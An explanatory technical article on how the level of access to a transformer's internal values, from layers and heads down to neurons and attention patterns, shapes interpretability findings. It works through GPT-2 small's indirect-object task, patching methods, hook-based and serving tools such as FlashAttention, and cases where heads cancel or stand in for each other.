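# How the granularity of access to internal computations shapes interpretability findings

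## What values does a transformer compute on the way to an answer?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model computes many thousands of these numbers, called activations, for every word of a text. Researchers record some activations, or overwrite some and see how the model's answer changes, then use the results to propose a mechanism. For example, they might propose that one part of the network detects that a name has occurred twice and a second part copies the other name to the output.

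To study the values a transformer computes, a researcher first chooses units, which may be whole layers, single neurons or something in between. The field has not agreed on which units are right. Even "feature", its usual word for a meaningful unit, can refer to a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists these senses and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis that assumes the wrong units is bound to fail.

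Convenience also affects which values researchers study, because common software gives easier access to a layer's inputs and outputs than to the values computed inside it. The granularity of a study is how finely the researcher divides the computation into units to read, change or score. To judge whether a researcher with access to other values would have reached a different conclusion about any mechanism in the literature, we need to know which values a transformer computes.

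### A sentence with a name missing

The example throughout is a small task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

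Wang and colleagues measured success mainly by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a candidate next word, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. Because the model exponentiates logits to get probabilities, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over other words.

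### Through one layer

GPT-2 small splits the prompt into 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma, and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is just the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately.

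Call the stream at position $i$, at the start of a layer, $x_i$. The attention block begins by normalising it:

$$\hat{x}_i = \gamma \odot \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \beta$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers in $x_i$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In both cases, a single number per position, the normalisation factor, rescales the whole vector.

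The block has 12 attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised input by three matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. (The formulas from here on leave out GPT-2's constant bias terms.)

$$q_i = W_Q \hat{x}_i, \qquad k_i = W_K \hat{x}_i, \qquad v_i = W_V \hat{x}_i$$

The attention score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. A softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that add up to one.

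$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad (j \le i)$$

A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions only. At the final "to" of the example, each head therefore has 14 weights, and over the whole prompt it has 105. The head uses them to mix the value vectors, and a further matrix converts the mixture back into 768 numbers, the per-head output:

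$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The attention output is the sum of the 12 per-head outputs, and the block adds it to the residual stream. Most code never computes the per-head outputs. Instead, it stacks the 12 mixtures and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is faster. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as running the heads separately and summing their outputs.

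The MLP block normalises the updated stream again, with its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, to give a vector $\hat{y}_i$. Each of its 3,072 hidden neurons computes one number from it:

$$n_u = g(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot \hat{y}_i)$$

The function $g$ is a nonlinearity. GPT-2 uses GELU, which passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to about zero. The 3,072 numbers are the MLP activations. Most recent models add a gate, so that a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the input, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write it:

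$$n_u = g(w^{\text{gate}}_u \cdot \hat{y}_i)\,(w^{\text{up}}_u \cdot \hat{y}_i)$$

A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count each one as two units, one per sign. With or without a gate, every neuron has a fixed output vector of 768 numbers. The MLP output is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, $\sum_u n_u w^{\text{out}}_u$, and the block adds it to the stream. In some models, including the Pythia family often used in interpretability work, the attention and MLP blocks read the same stream, so the MLP's input does not include the attention output from the same layer.

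After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Value | Size at one position in GPT-2 small | Is it a sum of other values? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 768 | Yes: the starting vector plus every earlier block's output |
| Normalised input | 768 | No |
| Query, key, value | 64 each, for every head | No |
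| Attention scores and pattern | One number per available position, for every head | No |
| Per-head output | 768 for every head | Yes: value vectors, weighted by the pattern and projected |
| Attention output | 768 | Yes: 12 per-head outputs |
| MLP activations | 3,072 | No |
| MLP output | 768 | Yes: 3,072 scaled neuron vectors |
| Logits | 50,257 | Only for a fixed final normalisation factor |

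Adding the 12 per-head outputs gives the attention output, but that sum does not determine the 12 vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the logits as a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP block. Researchers use these terms to credit a head with, say, half a logit in favour of "Mary". The terms add up exactly only if one treats the final normalisation factor as a constant, but that factor depends on the whole stream.

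The values also differ in whether their individual coordinates mean anything. Rotating the 768 axes of the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the number in each coordinate but leave the model equivalent. Rotating the MLP activations would change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Researchers say such activations have a privileged basis, which is a reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful more often than individual stream coordinates. Papers define "neuron" differently, however. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to any coordinate of any hidden vector, whereas Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for values that have just passed through such a nonlinearity. The narrower sense is safer when discussing granularity, because the broader one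 gives the same name to coordinates of the MLP output and of the MLP activations, which are quite different.

At the coarsest level, GPT-2 small has 12 layers, or 24 blocks if attention and MLP blocks are counted separately. Splitting the attention blocks gives 144 heads, which together with the 12 MLP blocks make 156 components. Splitting the MLP blocks gives 36,864 neurons. The jump from components to neurons is as steep in the newer models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

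### Reading a value and changing it

To read a value is to copy it out during a run and inspect it, for instance by looking at which words a head attends to. Reading can mislead, because a value may carry information that nothing later in the model uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the value and measure what happens to the output. For an output measure $m$, an input $x$, and an internal value $z$ that is normally $z_1$, the effect of setting it to $z_2$ is

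$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

This is the indirect effect, a quantity that interpretability researchers borrowed from the statistics of causation. In activation patching, $z_2$ comes from a run on another prompt. For example, the other prompt could be a version of the Mary and John sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs this second version and saves its internal values, runs the original and notes the logit difference, then runs the original again with one value replaced by its saved counterpart. The model recomputes everything downstream as usual. If the logit difference falls, the replaced value carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

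The meaning of "one chosen value" depends on the level. At the level of layers, it is the whole residual stream at one position, such as the final "to". Patching it before the first layer does nothing, because both sentences have the same word there. Patching it after the last layer flips the answer completely, because the logits at that position depend only on it. Patching at each layer in between shows where the information about the names arrives, but not what brought it there.

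At block level, the researcher overwrites only what one attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. Patching an attention block replaces the outputs of all 12 heads together. At head level, the patch replaces one head's output and leaves the other 11 alone. The researcher can also patch only the head's query or only its attention pattern, which separates where the head draws information from and what it does with that information. At neuron level, the patch changes one neuron's activation from $n_u$ to $n'_u$, which shifts the residual stream by $(n'_u - n_u)\,w^{\text{out}}_u$.

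Patching at finer levels takes more runs. For this one prompt, patching every neuron of GPT-2 small at every position takes 516,096 runs, while patching every block takes 336. Researchers who work with neurons therefore mostly rely on attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a few passes by multiplying the change in each value by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that value. The estimate can be poor where the model is strongly nonlinear. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

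The direction of the patch also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Noising, which pastes a value from the altered run into the original, tests whether that value is necessary for the answer. Denoising, which pastes a value from the original run into the altered one, tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. If the answer requires two units together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone doesn't restore it, so denoising them one at a time would miss both. If either unit alone is enough, noising them one at a time would miss both.

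The choice of second prompt also determines what an experiment can find. Swapping "John" for "Mary" reveals the parts of the model that track who receives the drink, but not the parts that only detect that the next word should be a person's name, because that is true of both prompts.

Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes a unit's contribution altogether. Zero ablation sets the unit's value to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy and suggested that later parts of the model may rely on the unit's average value as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, replacing each value with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but erases the information about which name is repeated. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the output measure or corruption method can also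 lead to different interpretability findings. When two studies at different granularities disagree, one therefore has to check whether they also differ in these choices.

### Circuits and learned units

Most of this work tries to find a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for a behaviour. Its nodes are units at whatever level the researcher has picked, and its edges are connections from one unit's output to another's input. Because every block adds to the same stream, a component can directly influence any later component, not just those in the next layer. GPT-2 small has 11,611 possible edges between components, counting the starting vectors as one source and the logits as one destination. The total is 32,491 if each head's query, key and value count as separate destinations.

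To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The degree to which it survives is the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the indirect object task, and with the other heads ablated the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which comes to 87%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes the same task, use a normalised version:

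$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. The subtraction removes credit for performance that remains even when everything is ablated. If a fully ablated GPT-2 small still had a logit difference of 1.00 (an invented figure), 87% would fall to 82%. Some studies also report completeness, which checks that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. A circuit thus depends partly on the procedure used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) states in its definition that what one discovers varies with how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness.

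Nodes can also be learned. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train small auxiliary networks to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of features $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, most of them zero, and reconstructs $x$ from the few that are active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes transcoders, which have the same form but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the block's computation, while an SAE only redescribes a vector. Both are approximations, and whatever they fail to reconstruct is missing from the explanation unless the researcher tracks it separately.

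### Units, connections and positions

So far granularity has meant the size of the units. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues order the options from whole layers through heads and neurons to arbitrary directions in activation space, and describe the trade-offs at each step. Layers are few and quick to search, but knowing that a layer matters explains little. Neurons are numerous, but one can still list them all. There are infinitely many directions, so one has to train something to find them, and the training introduces its own errors.

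Studies also differ in how finely they treat connections between components. Ordinary patching of a head changes what every later component receives. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to chosen destinations. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A and B that only path patching can distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or dampens the result. Researchers scoring a finished circuit can likewise keep every outgoing connection of each unit in it, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, or only the connections that the search selected, which is edge-level evaluation.

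The remaining dimension is token position. A head runs at all 14 positions of the example but may matter only at the second "John". Many automatic methods give each edge a single score, summed over positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point to two errors this causes: large effects of opposite sign cancel, and a small effect at many positions outranks a large one at a single position. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they found that 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed when they prevented scores from cancelling, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data.

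A study can be fine-grained in one of these respects and coarse in another. Wang and colleagues separated heads, paths and positions, and their 26 heads amount to 1.1% of all pairs of head and position, but they did not intervene on the MLP blocks or the normalisation steps. A researcher with access only to block outputs could have run the same sentences through the same model, but would have had 24 values to patch at each position and could not have identified individual heads.

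## Which of these values can current tools reach?

Software largely determines whether a researcher can patch 144 separate heads or only 24 block outputs. Most open language models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. Programmers build PyTorch models out of modules, named objects whose forward function takes an input and returns an output. A layer is a module, as are its attention block and each of that block's weight matrices.

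### What a forward hook can catch

The standard way to read an activation is with a forward hook, a function that the researcher attaches to a module. PyTorch runs the hook after the module finishes and passes it the module's input and output. The hook can copy the output or return a replacement for the rest of the model to use. According to the PyTorch reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, changing the input then has no effect, because the forward function has already run. To change the input, the researcher needs a pre-hook, which runs just before the module. Neither kind of hook can reach values that the forward function computes but does not return.

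Which values a hook can reach depends on where the programmer drew the module boundaries. In the GPT-2 code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, one module computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads, so a hook there collects all three. A pre-hook on the attention block's final projection collects each head's mixture of value vectors, and multiplying a mixture by the right slice of the projection matrix gives that head's output. The attention scores and the softmax are computed between these two modules by plain function calls, which hooks can't attach to. The normalisation module returns the normalised vector but not the factor it divided by.

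*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists queries, keys, values and MLP values among the things that PyTorch hooks can extract, but notes that the hooks work only at module boundaries. Most interpretability libraries rely on these hooks at their core (Poupart, 2025, *TDHook*), so many specialised tools have the same limit.

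TorchLens (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) records operations instead of modules. It saves the result of every intermediate operation in a PyTorch model, including those that belong to no module. This captures the attention softmax if the model's code computes it as a separate operation. Most fast implementations compute all of attention in one fused operation, so for them TorchLens records only what that operation returns.

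### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, a common starting point for circuit research, originally used a more laborious method. Its developers rewrote every supported model in a single implementation and placed hook points at the values they cared about. A hook point is a small module that returns its input unchanged, so it creates a new module boundary without affecting the computation.

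This gave researchers the same names and fine-grained access in every supported model. But each new architecture had to fit the common implementation, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls this the project's biggest pain point. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead wraps the original Hugging Face code and uses a short adapter for each architecture to map its parts to common names. Larson counts 48 architectures and 9,000 models that work this way, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0.

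TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* still lists hook points for queries, keys, values, attention scores, the attention pattern and the MLP neurons' values before the nonlinearity. However, the names need checking, because the page gives the same hook two old names, one for the attention output and one for the residual stream after attention, which are different values. It also lists the normalisation hook "scale" as having the size of a whole vector, although the normalisation factor is one number per position.

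Version 3.0 also changed a default that affects the numbers themselves. Older versions adjusted a model's weights on loading, in ways that leave its predictions alone but make its internal values easier to interpret. The first adjustment, folding, moves the learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ of a normalisation step into the weight matrix $W$ that comes next. Writing $z$ for the vector after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation,

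$$W(\gamma \odot z + \beta) = \big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,z + W\beta$$

Folding leaves the matrix output unchanged, but the normalised input becomes $z$ rather than $\gamma \odot z + \beta$. The second adjustment, centring, shifts every vector that a block writes to the residual stream so that its coordinates average zero. This doesn't change GPT-2's output, because each normalisation step subtracts the mean anyway, but it would change the output of a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. A third adjustment centres the unembedding matrix, so that the logits at each position average zero over the vocabulary. The probabilities stay the same, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect the softmax.

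The TransformerLens migration guide describes the end of these defaults as the biggest behavioural change. The new version keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for the old processing, so two researchers can load the same model, read a value under the same name and get different numbers. Suppose a head raises the logit of every word in the vocabulary by one. The head appears to favour "Mary" by one logit with raw weights, but not at all with a centred unembedding. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the same either way, which is one reason to prefer it.

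The nnsight library has always worked on the model's original code. A researcher writes a block of Python that reads or overwrites a module's output as if the value already existed, and the library runs those lines when the model reaches that module. Source tracing gives access to values between module boundaries by exposing the variables inside a forward function.

Source tracing reaches much further than hooks but depends on how someone else wrote the code. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) used it to provide attention patterns under one name across many architectures. Users have to switch the model to "eager" attention, a slower implementation that computes the pattern as a separate step, and a new Hugging Face release can break access by renaming a variable. Attention patterns were not yet available for four of the model classes that otherwise worked. Access to queries, keys, values and MLP activations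 was left for future work, so the standard interface consisted of the inputs and outputs of layers and blocks, plus the attention pattern.

Even access at the boundaries can fail without warning. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers returned an activation tensor instead of a tuple containing one, and that this silently broke many experiments. Code that took the first item used to get the activations for all prompts in a batch, but after the change it got only those for the first prompt. The nnterp package runs tests whenever it loads a model, such as checking that the weights in each attention pattern sum to one, and these tests caught the problem on the first day.

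### Why fast models never store the attention pattern

Eager attention is slow because of the size of the pattern. A head has one weight for every pair of positions, so doubling the text quadruples the pattern. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) puts the pattern for one layer with 32 heads at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000. A graphics processor (GPU) computes quickly in a small on-chip memory but exchanges data with its large main memory much more slowly. Eager attention writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, then writes the pattern and reads that back.

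FlashAttention, a method that Dao and colleagues published in 2022, gets the same attention output without doing this. The obstacle is the softmax denominator, which needs every score in the row. FlashAttention keeps a running denominator and corrects earlier results as it goes. For one query, it holds three things on the chip: the largest score so far, $m$; the sum of exponentials so far, $\ell$; and an unfinished output vector, $O$. It then works through the keys in blocks:

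1. Compute the scores $s_j$ for the keys in the current block, and the new maximum $m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j)$.
2. Compute provisional weights $\tilde{p}_j = e^{s_j - m'}$. Subtracting the maximum prevents the exponentials from overflowing.
3. Shrink the earlier totals by $a = e^{m - m'}$ and add the new terms: $\ell \leftarrow a\ell + \sum_j \tilde{p}_j$ and $O \leftarrow aO + \sum_j \tilde{p}_j v_j$.
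4. Discard the scores and provisional weights, replace $m$ with $m'$, and load the next block.

After the last block, $O/\ell$ is exactly the mixture of value vectors that standard attention would have produced.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a query has scores of 1, 2 and 4 with three words, and that the first two words form one block. After that block, the maximum is 2 and the running sum is $e^{-1} + 1 = 1.37$, so the second word seems to get 73% of the attention. When the third word is processed, the maximum rises to 4, the old sum shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2}$, and the new sum is 1.19. The true weights are 4%, 11% and 84%, but by then the first two scores have been discarded. The three final weights never exist together, so no hook or source trace could copy them.

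### Getting the pattern back

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used engines for serving models to many users at once, run attention of this kind by default. The simplest remedy is to switch it off. Yu and colleagues did so to demonstrate DMI-Lib, their system for collecting activations, on a sentence of the Mary and John type in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. In a single run they recorded every head's pattern and found one head in which a repeated name attends back to its first occurrence, as Wang and colleagues had seen in GPT-2 small. They did not intervene on the head, so whether Qwen uses it to choose the name remains open.

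Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, instead modified FlashAttention itself. Their version, FlashInspect, exports the weights that exceed a chosen threshold. As the example above shows, a word's provisional share can only fall as more blocks arrive, so at each block FlashInspect saves every key whose share is above the threshold at that moment. With a threshold of 50%, it would save the second word at 73% and the third at 84%. Once the final denominator is known, a short second step computes the true weights and drops the second word. This method captures every weight above the threshold. Because weights sum to one, a threshold of 10% yields at most ten per query, however long the text.

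On Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token prompts, FlashInspect increased the time per generated token by 4.9%, while recomputing the attention scores increased it by 22.7%. However, FlashInspect exports only the scores above a threshold. With a 10% threshold, it would export nothing for a head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens.

Many uses need only a summary of the attention pattern, and Volodichev and colleagues worked out which summaries take little extra compute. Finding the total weight on the prompt takes almost no extra compute, because FlashAttention can keep a second running sum over prompt positions only, shrink it by the same factor $a$, and divide by $\ell$ at the end. Finding the total weight that a word receives from all later positions takes far more. Each of those positions has its own denominator, which is final only after its last block, so the GPU has to compute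 every score again.

| What the researcher wants to know | Extra attention scores to compute |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a position's weights, its largest weight, its total weight on the prompt | None |
| Weight on the position itself, on the previous token or on the first token | A few per position |
| Total weight that each token receives | All of them, a second time |
| The whole pattern | All of them, and the memory to store them |

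Collecting such statistics from every head of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. These statistics are enough for five published hallucination detectors.

The last option is to store queries and keys while the model runs and compute the attention patterns of selected heads afterwards, as *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does. The user lists those heads in a configuration file, and so must already know which ones matter.

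### Reading from a model in service

Serving engines create a second difficulty, which affects all values, not just attention. To save time, they record the GPU instructions for one pass through the model as a "CUDA graph" and replay it for later tokens without going back to Python. Forward hooks are Python functions, so the replay skips them. Researchers who want to use ordinary hooks have to turn off the replay, which slows the model down. Compilers, which rearrange a model's operations for speed, cause a similar problem, though PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) describes tools that print values from compiled code without interrupting it.

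DMI-Lib and ORIGAMI can both observe a model during replay because they make the observation one of the recorded GPU instructions. Yu and colleagues placed seven observation points in each layer of three models and found that PyTorch hooks added 47% to the running time on average, nnsight 62% and DMI-Lib 3.6%. Blum and colleagues altered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the delay between generated tokens rose by 154% with nnsight, 443% with TransformerLens and 1.2% with ORIGAMI. These differences matter much more for monitoring a live service than for a researcher patching GPT-2 overnight. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 observation points, including attention patterns, DMI-Lib's overhead rose to between 575% and 726% because the link between the GPU and the computer could not carry the data fast enough.

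Some tools expose only coarse values. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) offers four: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and the result of the final normalisation. Khatri found that even these can be misread. In vLLM's code for Llama models, a layer returns a pair of tensors, and the next layer adds them together. A hook that takes the first of the pair, as it would in Hugging Face's code, gets the MLP output instead of the residual stream. Both have the same shape, so the mistake is easy to miss. When Khatri compared vLLM with Hugging Face on small test models, correct readings agreed to within one part in a thousand, whereas this mistake would produce an error about as large as the value itself.

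### How observing a value can change it

Yu and colleagues tested whether copying internal values alters them in Qwen3-0.6B, running on vLLM. They compared the model's output bit for bit with and without each observation point, in the two common number formats, 16-bit (bfloat16) and 32-bit.

| Observed value | Output in 16-bit | Output in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, normalised inputs | Identical | Identical |
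| Queries and keys | Altered | Identical |
| Values, head mixtures, attention output | Identical | Identical |
| MLP input, activations and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation, logits | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and pattern | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The alteration comes from an optimisation called fusion. A compiler can merge consecutive operations into a single GPU program that keeps the intermediate results on the chip, at 32-bit precision. To copy one of those results, the GPU must first write it to main memory in the model's storage format. If that format is bfloat16, which has two to three significant decimal digits, 1.23 becomes 1.2266, and the next operation uses the rounded number. A 32-bit model stores the value without rounding it, so the difference disappears in the last column.

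Such differences are tiny next to a logit difference of 3.56, but they could change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, after which the generated texts diverge. They also complicate the search for weak effects, because a researcher who compares an observed run with an unobserved one measures the effect of the observation along with that of the patch. Observing both runs in the same way removes the problem. Rounding affects stored attention patterns too. Volodichev and colleagues found that the statistics they computed on the chip were three to four orders of magnitude more accurate than those from a stored 16-bit pattern.

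### Which values do published methods use?

Before designing ORIGAMI, Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods that monitor or steer a model while it runs, such as probes that detect hallucinations and interventions that make a model refuse. They grouped the methods into ten types and recorded where each type reads or writes. The counts below assign each method the location of its type.

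| Location | Methods that only read | Methods that write |
|---|---|---|
| After the MLP block | 3 | 9 |
| After the MLP or attention block | 0 | 1 |
| Inside the attention block, before the scores | 0 | 1 |
| Attention scores | 4 | 0 |
| Router | 0 | 2 |

A router is the part of a mixture-of-experts model that selects which of several MLP blocks process a token. Thirteen of the 20 methods work at the output of a block, where an ordinary hook is enough. All four that use attention scores read them without changing them, and none works on individual MLP neurons.

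This fits the suspicion that researchers favour module boundaries for convenience, but it is weak evidence. The survey covers methods that might run in a live service, where using a single vector per layer is attractively simple. It largely omits circuit research, which routinely examines single heads. Block outputs may also be popular because they work well enough for detection and steering, and a count of methods cannot distinguish that explanation from convenience.

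### Reading, changing and recomputing

A researcher can still work out a value that hooks cannot reach. A module's output is a fixed function of its input and weights, so anyone who has both can compute the values in between. For an attention pattern, the normalised inputs and the head's query and key matrices are enough.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, did this in a model that controls a robot arm. One of its attention heads reliably picks out the object the arm is about to approach, and the researchers used that information at every step to help the arm avoid other objects. They saved the input of one layer with a hook, let the model run as usual, and separately computed a single block of that head's pattern, from the robot's action tokens to the image. This took 0.8 of the safety system's 49 milliseconds because they needed only one head and had already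 found it. Computing the patterns of every head at every layer over a long text would take the time and memory that FlashAttention is designed to save. Time and memory therefore often limit which values can be read, and rounding introduces small differences in the recomputed values.

Changing a value is harder. If a researcher recomputes a pattern on the side and edits the copy, the model carries on with the original. There are two ways to make the edit count. One is to enter the computation, with a hook point or source tracing, and overwrite the pattern before the model uses it. The other is to rerun the rest of the module by hand. To replace a head's weights $a_{ij}$ with $a'_{ij}$, one computes the head's new output and swaps it for the old one in the attention output:

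$$\text{attn}'_i = \text{attn}_i - W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j + W_O \sum_{j \le i} a'_{ij} v_j$$

An ordinary forward hook can then return $\text{attn}'_i$ in place of the module's own output. So even a tool that can access only module boundaries supports, in principle, interventions on a single weight in a single head. But the researcher has to reimplement part of the module correctly for each architecture, which is work the libraries were supposed to save.

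The new serving tools add more ways to read internal values than to change them. FlashInspect exports attention weights but does not change them. The plug-in by Ko and colleagues can report on individual heads, but its steering function alters only the hidden states of whole layers. Undercurrent can stop a response but cannot edit an activation. With only these three tools, a researcher could observe that a head attends to "Mary" but could not test whether the answer depends on that attention.

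### What outsiders can get

Recomputation requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-2, so a researcher with enough hardware can access every value described so far. For models too large to run locally, nnsight can send the same code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts open models for research. The code runs on NDIF's machines, where it can read and change activations much as it would on a laptop. Users need an access key and can only work with models that NDIF hosts.

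Developers of closed models can access all the internal values, but paying customers usually get only text, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Khatri notes that safety filters outside such a model have only text to work with. Volodichev and colleagues have a small open model read the closed model's answer, then use the small model's activations to judge whether the source text supports it. On two of three benchmarks, a detector built on a 4-billion-parameter model beat the best of nine language models that had to give a verdict in words. Because the activations come from the small model, they can help show that an answer is wrong, but not how the closed model arrived at it.

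## Why can the output of a whole block hide what its parts do?

An attention block affects later layers only through the vector it adds to the residual stream at each position, so a tool that can access only block outputs still captures everything the block passes on. If a researcher saves those vectors and pastes them back in, the rest of the model runs exactly as before, whatever happened inside the block.

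But the vectors do not show how the block computed them, because infinitely many sets of head outputs give the same sum. A researcher who works only with the sum can therefore misjudge the mechanism. Small invented examples make this easy to check.

### Parts that cancel

Suppose one head in a block adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 1.8. The block as a whole adds 0.2, the same as a block whose two heads each add 0.1. A researcher who ranks blocks by how much the logit falls without them would put this one near the bottom and might never examine its heads. Yet removing the first head alone would lower the logit by 2.0, and removing the second alone would raise it by 1.8.

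GPT-2 small has heads that oppose each other like this. Wang and colleagues label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, counting both from zero. On the indirect object task, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they call name movers, attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to the name but lower its logit. Heads 10.0 and 10.7 are in the same attention block, whose output contains only the net result.

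*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier components predict "love". The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more probable. For 84.7% of the words in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

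In the Mary and John sentence, the word that earlier components favour is the right answer, so head 10.7, which is useful in general, works against the task. It responds to the two name movers in layer 9 rather than to heads in its own layer, because heads in the same block run in parallel and cannot use each other's output. The more strongly those two name movers promote "Mary", the more strongly head 10.7 suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues warn that looking only for units that help with a task can leave such heads out of the explanation.

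Whole layers also partly cancel each other in many newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. The average effect is modest. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 makes their sum about 11% shorter than if they were perpendicular. But the correction is targeted, because when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's reversal changed to match. Someone who reads the stream only after every second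 layer would miss material that one layer added and the next removed.

### Units that stand in for each other

Redundancy makes single units look unimportant. Suppose either of two heads in successive layers can add 2.0 to a logit, and the later head contributes only when the earlier one fails. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 2.0. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing them together gives the correct total but doesn't show that one head would have been enough.

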